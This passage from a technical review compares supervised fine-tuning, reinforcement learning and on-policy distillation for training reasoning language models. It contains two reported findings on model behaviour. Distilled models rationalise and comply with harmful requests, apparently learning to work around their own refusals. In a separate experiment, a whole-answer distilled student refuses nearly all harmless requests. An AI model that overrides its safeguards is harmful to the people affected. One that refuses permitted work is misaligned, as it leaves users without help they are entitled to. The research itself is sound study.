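Varied instructions taught the model to read the names of the moves but did not help with harder puzzles. Reasoning traces helped with harder puzzles and with cards worth more than any number in training. With both varied instructions and reasoning traces, SFT beat RL in every comparison except five-card hands with a Llama model, where RL led by 37% to 23%.

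The comparison favours SFT somewhat. The RL model apparently trained without varied instructions, and the Llama version learned Sokoban poorly, solving only 43% of ordinary puzzles. The SFT models also learned from traces by a Qwen3-8B teacher that Lin and colleagues had already trained on each task with RL. The experiment is therefore good evidence that distillation can pass on skills that still work when the rules change. Chu and colleagues' SFT examples contained no long reasoning traces, so their result is weaker evidence about students like those distilled from R1.

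### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 released models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as coding and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. They measured transfer as

$$100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}},$$

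which is negative when a model improves at mathematics but gets worse elsewhere. These are some of the results for tasks that need little reasoning:

| Model | Training | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|
| R1's 7B student | SFT | −3.1 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | SFT | −28.0 |
| s1.1, 7B | SFT | −166.3 |
| s1.1, 32B | SFT | −36.8 |
| LIMO, 32B | SFT | −6.7 |
| General-Reasoner, 14B | SFT | −56.6 |
| General-Reasoner, 14B | RL | +38.9 |
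| SimpleRL, 7B | RL | +11.4 |
| DAPO-32B | RL | −6.8 |

The RL models generally transferred better, though DAPO-32B did no better than LIMO, and R1's student had only a small net loss. The two General-Reasoner models share a base model, so comparing them is fairer than most of the other comparisons.

Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base with 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy on correct reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B and another with GRPO.

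| Test | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v2 | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
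| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two models scored similarly in mathematics but very differently on other tasks. On the last four tests, the average was 45.7 before training. It fell to 21.1 in the model trained with SFT and rose to 53.2 in the model trained with RL.

Some of that loss probably reflects the format of the answers. On HaluEval, the model judges whether content is true or made up, so guessing should score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model rarely gave an answer the test software could read, perhaps because it reasoned at length where the software expected one word. RL's gain on CoQA is also inflated. The base model scored only 10.0, so RL's improvement to 28.2 counts as a relative gain of 182%, which accounts for most of RL's positive transfer index. The losses on IFEval and LiveCodeBench are harder to attribute to answer format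 or scoring.

### Longer training on the same kind of data

In that experiment, Huan and colleagues trained with SFT only briefly, for one and a half passes or about 140 updates, to match their RL run. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, used the same base model and teacher with about 20,000 mathematics problems. After one pass of 80 updates, they too saw large gains in mathematics and losses on IFEval. But when they continued for eight passes, performance on many other tasks recovered and then exceeded the base model's.

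| Test | Base | Teacher's traces, one pass | Teacher's traces, eight passes | Short human solutions, eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 48.0 | 66.0 | 14.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v2 | 37.5 | 45.4 | 55.1 | 20.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1 | 46.8 | 63.3 | 38.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 59.8 | 68.9 | 52.8 |
| HaluEval | 54.7 | 75.2 | 72.8 | 62.7 |

(The one-pass run in this table used smaller batches, so every trained model had 640 updates.)

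SFT raised the HaluEval score here even after one pass, which supports the suspicion that Huan and colleagues' very low figure came from the answer format. The last column shows the results of SFT on the same problems with human-written solutions, which were often short and incomplete. This lowered most scores, so a researcher who used those solutions would have concluded that SFT does not transfer.

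The traces did not have to resemble the test questions to raise scores. Ren and colleagues trained another copy only on traces for Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Its AIME 2024 score rose to 41.7 and its GPQA Diamond score to 53.0, though its IFEval score fell slightly. The game involves almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic and no science, so the student must have learned something about how to search for an answer and check it.

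Not every model recovers. Qwen3-1.7B gained little or got worse on every test, and Qwen3-8B improved by only 1.9 points on LiveCodeBench. InternLM2.5-20B, which is from a different family, ended 4.2 points lower on IFEval. Results also depend on the teacher. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that students of DeepSeek-R1-0528 did worse on reasoning tests than students of gpt-oss-120b, even though they fitted their training data better. Removing traces that often changed direction raised AIME 2025 scores by up to 5.1 points. This result complicates Hu and colleagues' view that distilled students do well because of frequent changes of approach.

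Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same base model and problems, with the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but the results on general tasks were mixed. They do not conclude that SFT is better in general, because total compute differed and GRPO is sensitive to its settings.

After longer training on traces, all three models that Ren and colleagues tested became much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same solutions with the reasoning removed did much less damage. After training on full traces, 67.3% of responses to harmful requests contained rationalisations such as "for educational purposes", compared with 31.0% after training without the reasoning and 6.3% for the base model. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep working around obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse.

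### Staying close to the starting model

Researchers call the loss of old abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. RL causes less of it than SFT, and the leading explanation is that RL trains the model on answers it already gives, while SFT can train it on answers it would almost never have written.

Let $p$ be the model's starting distribution over answers to a question, and $p(S)$ its chance of answering correctly. If training removed the wrong answers and kept the correct ones in their original proportions, the new distribution would be

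$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(S)} \quad \text{for each correct answer } y.$$

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that removing a model's incorrect solutions and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives the always-correct distribution $q$ closest to the model's original distribution $p$, as measured by $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. The distance is $-\log p(S)$, where $p(S)$ is the model's original probability of being correct. Suppose a model is wrong half the time and otherwise writes one of three correct solutions, with probabilities of 40%, 9% and 1%. Keeping only the correct solutions changes these to 80%, 18% and 2%, a distance of $\log 2$, or about 0.7. If the model instead learns to copy perfectly a teacher that always writes the third solution, it is also always correct, but its distance from $p$ is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that RL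 tends toward the closest always-correct distribution, though under assumptions that neural networks do not generally meet.

One study measured forgetting by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with many settings each for SFT and RL. It then compared SFT and RL models that had reached the same accuracy on the new task. RL left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply in mathematics, where R1 had generated the training traces. In science, SFT on larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities.

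The distance from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. Huan and colleagues' models fit this pattern. On IFEval prompts, their RL model had a KL divergence of 0.019 from the base model, compared with 0.283 for a version fine-tuned on the teacher's short answers.

### The reward or the self-generated data?

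RL differs from SFT in two ways that could explain this. It trains on the model's own answers, and it makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two separately on the science task. Training only on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh as it learned, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Adding wrong answers to SFT as examples to avoid did not reduce forgetting. The reduced forgetting therefore came from the self-generated data, although the reward was still needed to pick out the correct answers.

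Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained instruction-tuned models on one task and measured the average drop in performance on others, including tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. For SFT, they trained the models on answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
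|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

(Gains and losses in points. A negative loss is an improvement.)

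Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm that doesn't calculate advantages learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot roughly as little.

The training data also had to come from a recent version of the model. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on correct general-knowledge answers it had written before training, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. This is surprising because, in Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, such answers represent the correct distribution closest to the starting model. Repeated training on a few fixed samples probably pushes the model well past that distribution, which is consistent with the fine-tuned model's measured KL divergence being almost ten times that of the GRPO model. Generating new answers at the start of each training pass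 removed most of the forgetting in the Qwen models that Chen and colleagues tested.

Distance explains only part of the forgetting. Across Chen and colleagues' models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. In a simplified simulation, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far enough from what the model already did.

Distillation can also provide this benefit, since it comes mainly from the data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers collected during an RL run, and these models forgot only slightly more than the RL models. In Shenfeld and colleagues' classifier experiment, SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs matched RL, and SFT did better than RL when the labels were chosen to be as close as possible to the original model's. In these cases the training data stayed close to what the student might have produced. R1's students were trained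 on traces from a much larger model with different pretraining, so they lacked this protection, which may have contributed to their weak multilingual and chat scores.

On-policy distillation is the most direct remedy, because the student trains on answers it writes itself. Other methods still use the teacher's answers but limit how much training on them disrupts the student. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) uses sampling to bring existing answers closer to the student's own distribution before ordinary SFT, and *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) limits how far each update can move the model.

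### Tool use and other long tasks

Evidence from mathematics may not apply to agents, which take many actions and must respond to the result of each one. Small differences in reliability per step can become large differences over a long task. If errors were independent, Chu and colleagues' RL model, which achieved 91.8% accuracy per step in text navigation, would have a 43% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake. The starting checkpoint, at 80.8%, would have a 12% chance, and the SFT model would almost never succeed.

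Shenfeld and colleagues' results extended beyond written answers. RL again caused less forgetting than SFT on tool use, which they scored by whether the model made the right software calls. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. RL largely preserved the old skill, while SFT on another model's successful attempts damaged it.

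But RL is harder to start on tasks that need a long series of correct actions. Lin and colleagues' models earned almost no reward on their puzzles until after ten SFT updates on reasoning traces. Many agent developers therefore use both methods. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several agents trained by SFT and then RL, including one whose SFT stage used a 70-billion-parameter teacher. *TSRL* (2026) adds expert demonstrations during RL for agents that learn one task after another. It reports better results and less forgetting than the methods it compares against.

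Developers can also guard against forgetting during SFT itself. The SFT stage of *OffSeeker* (2026), a web-research agent, used 33,000 records of proprietary models searching the internet, filtered for correct answers and working tool calls. Its developers mixed in examples of other tasks so that the agent would not lose skills such as running code.

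## Why fixed teacher answers fall short, and distillation on the student's own answers

Besides limiting forgetting, on-policy distillation trains a student to continue its own writing, which training on a teacher's finished answers cannot do. If a student trained only on the teacher's answers makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, the text so far is unlike anything it trained on, so it is more likely to make further mistakes.

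### How mistakes accumulate

Imitation learning, where a machine learns to drive or play a game by copying an expert, has long had this problem. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If a learner chooses wrongly with probability $\epsilon$ at each step along the expert's path, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps. This is because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about $\epsilon$, and that mistake can lead to mistakes on up to $T$ steps.

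R1's students write roughly 10,000 tokens on an AIME problem. If a student slips on one token in 10,000, its chance of finishing such an answer without a slip is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

The student slips once per answer on average. This produces only one bad token if slips don't affect later tokens, but can produce many more if they do. In one sequence-prediction task that Ross and colleagues cite, the same slip rate produces about 2,800 wrong outputs out of 10,000, because each slip leaves the later outputs wrong until another slip happens to reverse it.

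Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, trains the learner on situations it gets into by itself:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner attempt the task, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the expert's choices to the training set, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

The bound on extra mistakes then becomes roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate on its own path and $u$ is the most extra mistakes that one wrong step can cause if the expert takes over immediately after it. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and mistakes grow only in proportion to $T$. When a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying.

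### When longer answers are no harder to copy

The 37% figure exaggerates the problem for language models. Many departures from the teacher's wording are harmless, since a correct solution can be written in many ways. A reasoning model can also catch some of its own mistakes. If it corrected nine slips out of ten, its chance of finishing 10,000 tokens with no uncorrected slip would rise to about 90%. R1's traces include false starts and recoveries, so even offline training includes examples of correction, although the mistakes are R1's rather than the student's.

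Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, also show that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for models trained with the usual SFT loss. The older analysis bounds the error at a single step and then multiplies by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues instead treat each complete trace as one example. This works because the SFT loss is the negative log probability of the whole trace, so minimising it fits the student's distribution over complete answers. If scores range from 0 to 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

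$$\text{teacher's score} - \text{student's score} \le \sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of traces and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce. The length $T$ does not appear, so long traces need not be harder to copy than short ones.

For this to hold, the total score for an answer must stay within a fixed range however long the answer is, as it does with pass/fail grading. The student must also use the same parameters for every token, as language models do, and must be able to reproduce the teacher exactly. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, consulting the expert during training cannot improve on copying in this setting. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's error did not grow with the length of the task. A small language-generation test gave similar but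 less clear results.

A 32-billion-parameter student probably cannot reproduce a 671-billion-parameter teacher exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that length can matter again when the student is too limited to represent its target, as when a powerful teacher is distilled into a weaker student. Even if the best model the student could become is within a squared distance $\varepsilon^2$ of the teacher, measured over complete answers, ordinary next-token training may produce a model whose squared distance is proportional to $\varepsilon^2 T$, where $T$ is the answer's length in tokens. SFT finds the model with the lowest total loss over tokens, which need not be the one whose complete answers are closest to the teacher's. This could help explain why the smallest students in Li and colleagues' experiments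 did worse with long traces than with short solutions.

In the same result, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each token can suffer this factor of $T$ in the worst case, including on-policy methods like DAgger that train on the learner's own path. Avoiding the factor is possible in principle, but they show that substantially reducing it is computationally hard even for a simple class of models. The theory therefore gives reasons to expect on-policy distillation to help small students but doesn't guarantee that it will.

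### A student too small for two solutions

A student with limited capacity has to give up part of what its teacher does, and the loss determines which part. The forward KL divergence averages over what the teacher writes, so it is large when the student neglects something the teacher often does. The reverse KL divergence averages over what the student writes, so it is large when the student does something the teacher rarely would:

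$$\text{forward} = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}, \qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)},$$

where $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ the student's.

Imagine a teacher that solves a problem by method A half the time and by method B the other half, and almost never confuses them. A small student could try to learn both methods and often mix them up, or it could learn only A:

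| | Method A | Method B | Confused mixture | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | – | – |
| Student that tries both | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student that learns only A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL, which SFT minimises, favours the student that tries both methods and is right 70% of the time over the one that learns only method A and is right 99% of the time. Reverse KL favours the second student, but that student has no other method to try when A fails.

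A student trained with reverse KL is also slow to learn anything it would almost never write. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the teacher gives one a probability of 0.5 while the student gives it 0.0001. Under forward KL, the gradient on that token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is the difference between the two probabilities, or about 0.5. Under reverse KL, the gradient has the student's probability as a factor, so it is only about 0.0009, more than 500 times smaller.

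In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) prove this difference in general and test it on code that used programming interfaces published after the student's release. Even when the student wrote the answers itself, it learned the new interfaces poorly with reverse KL but successfully with forward KL or a weighted sum of the two. Reverse KL matched or beat forward KL when the student was already fairly competent, especially when the teacher was much more capable. The direction of the KL divergence is thus a separate choice from which model writes the answers, although developers usually combine on-policy distillation with reverse KL.

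### When a better teacher makes a worse student

A stronger teacher may not help if the student's capacity is the limit. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They trained students on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text to match their teachers' full probability distributions, and measured how well each student predicted new text.

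As the teacher improved, the student usually improved at first and then got worse. The divergence between the two kept growing, which suggests that better teachers were harder to match. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. They found that a teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own prediction loss, so a difference in size alone does not explain the gap. How well a student can learn from a given teacher also depends on how much training the student receives.

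They also compared distillation with ordinary pretraining on the same text. For a student of a given size, distillation was more efficient up to a certain amount of training compute, if the teacher already existed or would have other uses. A developer who would need to train a teacher for just one student would do better to train the student directly. With enough data and compute, distillation could not beat ordinary pretraining.

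These were pretraining experiments, so their numerical laws may not apply to reasoning traces. Still, the capacity gap fits some of the reasoning results. QwQ-32B produced better students than R1 in Guha and colleagues' experiments, and the lowest-scoring of three teachers produced the best student in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. But differences in the style or format of the teachers' answers could also explain those results.

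### On-policy distillation step by step

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The steps below follow Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report from an American AI company:

1. The student writes an answer to each prompt, as it would in RL. The software records the probability the student gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads the student's answer and computes the probability it would have given to each of those tokens. It writes nothing itself.
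3. The software subtracts the student's log probability from the teacher's to get an advantage for every token.
4. An RL update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. The student then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

In symbols, the advantage of the token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

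where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3. If the student gave it 0.6 and the teacher 0.9, the advantage is about +0.4. Averaged over the student's choices, the advantage is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so these updates bring the student closer to the teacher.

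Step 2 needs only one pass of the teacher over the existing text, which takes much less compute than having the teacher write its own answer. The method needs no checker, and the student can learn from an unfinished answer. Unlike offline distillation, it requires access to the teacher's probabilities.

In one example, the student, Qwen3-4B, answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan by doing the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, gave low probabilities to tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the final wrong answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

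GRPO would have given every token in that answer the same advantage. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. If a model succeeds a quarter of the time, each result carries about 0.8 bits on average. On-policy distillation scores each of the answer's $N$ tokens, so the amount of information can grow with $N$, although many of the scores will be close to zero. The student can also learn from a problem on which all its attempts fail, which it can't do with GRPO.

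Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with RL, then distilled the result back into the original base model. The distilled copy reached its teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for RL. Allowing for its shorter answers and smaller batches, the lab estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute. Even distilling on a single problem, with 20 updates of 256 answers each, roughly matched the teacher's score. This was an unusually easy case for distillation, because the teacher and student were the same size and started from the same base model. Distillation also relied on the earlier RL run to find the behaviour it copied.

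### RL and on-policy distillation on Qwen3-8B

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* has the best direct comparison of RL and on-policy distillation. The Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter student that had already gone through offline distillation and trained one copy with each method, using only math and code problems. The last column shows the scores of Qwen3-32B, one of the two teacher models.

| Test | Offline distillation | Then RL | Then on-policy distillation | Qwen3-32B |
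|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 81.4 |
| AIME 2024, pass@64 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 | – |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 | 72.9 |
| AIME 2025, pass@64 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 | – |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 | 65.7 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 68.4 |
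| GPU-hours for the added stage | – | 17,920 | 1,800 | – |

On-policy distillation scored higher than RL on every test with a tenth of the GPU time. On AIME 2024, it closed 73% of the original student's gap to Qwen3-32B, while RL closed 48%. The student improved this much without gaining any parameters, so a large part of its gap after offline distillation did not come from its size.

The pass@64 scores are weak evidence that distillation expanded the range of problems the student could solve. Each increase of 3.3 or 3.4 points is one problem out of 30, so the total gain is two problems across two years of AIME.

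The comparison may also be unfair to RL. The Qwen team gives no learning curve for the RL run, so it is unclear whether its scores had levelled off or whether better settings would have raised them. However, the 1,800 GPU-hours do not appear to include training the teacher, which also went through RL. Still, the saving of about 16,000 GPU-hours applies to each student of this size, and the team distilled six students of various sizes.

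### Thinking Machines Lab's replication

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Qwen team's procedure with public data. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation, on roughly 77,000 prompts, then raised the score to 70%.

To estimate what SFT alone would have cost, they extended its learning curve, in which each further gain required a multiple of the previous data. It would have reached 70% at about 2 million examples. The table compares the compute in units of $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations:

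| Training | AIME 2024 | Teacher's compute | Student's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 400,000 examples | 60% | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Then SFT up to 2 million examples | about 70% (estimated) | 34 | 15 |
| Or on-policy distillation instead | 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

If the teacher's answers already exist, further SFT only requires compute to train the student, and on-policy distillation uses about one-ninth as much compute. The saving in GPU time is closer to 18-fold, because a teacher can score many tokens in parallel. If the developer also has to generate the teacher's answers, the saving is about 30-fold. These figures assume that the learning curve continues as predicted. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student of R1-0528 reached 86.0 on the same test with offline distillation, so SFT can exceed 70, but DeepSeek did not disclose how many examples it used.

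The researchers also replaced the planned teacher, Qwen3-32B, with Qwen3-8B because the smaller model worked slightly better, though they still calculated compute for the larger one. The teacher therefore had the same size and base model as the student, and had itself learned by on-policy distillation. The result confirms that the method takes little compute, but is weak evidence of how well a small student can learn from a much larger teacher.

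On-policy distillation can also restore abilities that a model lost in later training. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher on ordinary chat prompts:

| Model | Questions about company documents | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
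| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70–30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The model recovered most of its ability to follow instructions and kept what it had learned from the documents. But when the researchers used SFT to train Qwen3-32B on answers it had written before training, it became worse at following instructions. They suggest that each small batch differs slightly from the model's usual behaviour, so the first few updates change the model and the remaining answers no longer match what it would write. Chen and colleagues also found that answers collected before training can still cause severe forgetting.

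### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Ordinary on-policy distillation pulls a student toward its teacher and no further, since the loss is zero when the two match. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, found a way to continue past that point. Their method, published in February 2026, adds a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the student before training. The negative of the distillation loss can then be split into a reward and a penalty:

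$$-\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The reward is high for answers that the teacher favours more than the reference does, and the penalty limits how far the student moves from the reference. On-policy distillation is therefore equivalent to RL with this reward and an equally weighted KL penalty. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor $\lambda$, so that the best possible student satisfies, apart from a normalising constant,

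$$\log \pi_\theta = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}} + (\lambda - 1)\left(\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ reproduces the teacher, and a higher value exaggerates whatever distinguishes the teacher from the reference. Suppose the reference is the original student, which chooses the better of two approaches 20% of the time, and its RL-trained teacher chooses it 40% of the time. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the new student would choose it about 52% of the time. This setting would also exaggerate a bad habit the teacher picked up during RL.

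In mathematics and code, this method produced a 4-billion-parameter student that consistently beat the RL-trained specialists it learned from, all of which started from the same model as the student. It also improved on ordinary on-policy distillation when the teacher was a larger model. Using the larger teacher's pre-RL version as the reference worked better still, but developers often lack access to that version.

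Two papers from July 2026 extend this idea to teachers that are smaller than the student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) began with R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student and JustRL, a version of it trained further by RL. They rewarded a larger student for each token that RL had made more likely in the small model and penalised it for each token made less likely. A KL penalty kept the larger student close to its starting point. Subtracting the small model's preferences from before RL is meant to leave out its general limitations and keep only what RL changed.

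| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1's 1.5B student | 28.5 | 24.0 |
| JustRL 1.5B | 51.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1's 7B student | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

(Arrows show scores before and after training.)

The last two students were already ahead of JustRL, but learning from the change that RL had made still improved them. When Feng and colleagues instead used ordinary on-policy distillation to train R1's 7-billion-parameter student to imitate the finished JustRL model, the student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 56.7 to about 50.

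Training Qwen3-1.7B this way took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. Feng and colleagues compare this with Polaris, which applied RL directly to the same model and reached a similar score after at least a week on 32 GPUs, or more than 5,000 GPU-hours. The 32 GPU-hours exclude the RL that produced JustRL, but developers can reuse that small model to train many others.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, use a similar subtraction to build an artificial teacher. At each token, they take the difference between the logits of a small model after and before RL, and add it to those of the student's starting model. With a 4-billion-parameter specialist for each subject and Qwen3-8B as the student, they report these averages:

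| Model | Four mathematics tests | Three code tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8B student before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 4B teacher after RL | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| 8B student, ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| 8B student, artificial teacher | 51.8 | 60.9 |

The student outperformed its teacher in mathematics but not in code. The mathematics gain looks very large partly because Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. Their trained student scored 68.9 on AIME 2024, but Alibaba reports 76.0 for the original model with reasoning switched on. Much of the training may therefore have restored an ability the student already had.

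The artificial teacher can work without RL. When Yu and colleagues used the difference between 4-billion- and 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 models that had received no extra training, the student's mathematics average rose from 17.0 to 23.0. The RL-trained pair produced a much larger improvement, so most of the useful signal came from RL on the small model.

### How on-policy distillation fails

DAgger works best when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, but a language model acting as teacher may continue a flawed answer without correcting it. In *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied answers from small Qwen3 students taught by Qwen3-8B. After an early error, or once the student had begun to repeat itself, the teacher often predicted much the same continuation as the student. The KL divergence was then low, as if the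 student were doing well, so the teacher provided little correction. More than 60% of the sampled answers contained a long stretch of such agreement, though agreement can also mean that the student is reasoning correctly.

Xin and colleagues therefore stopped each answer once the divergence had stayed low for long enough. This cut the average training answer from 1,480 tokens to 596. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 30.3% to 31.1%, a gain small enough to be noise. The students lost no measurable accuracy from training on 60% fewer tokens, which suggests that much of the later feedback had little value.

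A different failure can arise when the student optimises its whole answer at once. This method scores each token partly by how closely the two models will agree on everything that follows, whereas the algorithm described by Thinking Machines Lab uses only the teacher's immediate preference. Strauss and colleagues show that whole-answer training favours tokens with easily matched continuations, even if the teacher would rarely choose those tokens. In their safety experiment, a Qwen3-1.7B student trained this way refused nearly all of a set of harmless requests, while its Qwen3-8B teacher refused only 17.5% of them. Refusals are presumably easy to match because both models continue them in much the same way. Students trained token by token did not have this problem.

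The uneven results in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* suggest that the choice of teacher can matter more than any of these details. A teacher very different from the student may assign high probability to tokens the student rarely generates, and the student learns those slowly with reverse KL. Thinking Machines Lab therefore recommends SFT first, which can make new tokens likely enough for the student to generate. The Qwen team's method has the same advantage because it uses offline distillation before on-policy distillation.

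## What developers do in production

Alibaba's comparison of RL and on-policy distillation on Qwen3-8B favoured distillation, and the company trained its smaller Qwen3 models that way. It reports no RL stage for these models, although they are commonly described as distilled and then improved with RL. Its largest Qwen3 models were first trained briefly to copy another model's answers, then trained with RL. By 2026, several developers had reversed that order, using RL to train specialist teachers and then distillation to combine the specialists in one model.

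### Qwen3's two training recipes

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes four stages for the two flagships, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B:

1. **Cold start.** QwQ-32B wrote several answers to each problem, and the flagships trained on a selection of them. The Qwen team first dropped problems that were hard to check or that an ordinary chat model could answer without reasoning. It then dropped answers that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed. It kept this stage short to leave the models room to improve during RL.
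2. **Reasoning RL.** The models practised on 3,995 problems with GRPO. Over 170 steps, the 235-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1.
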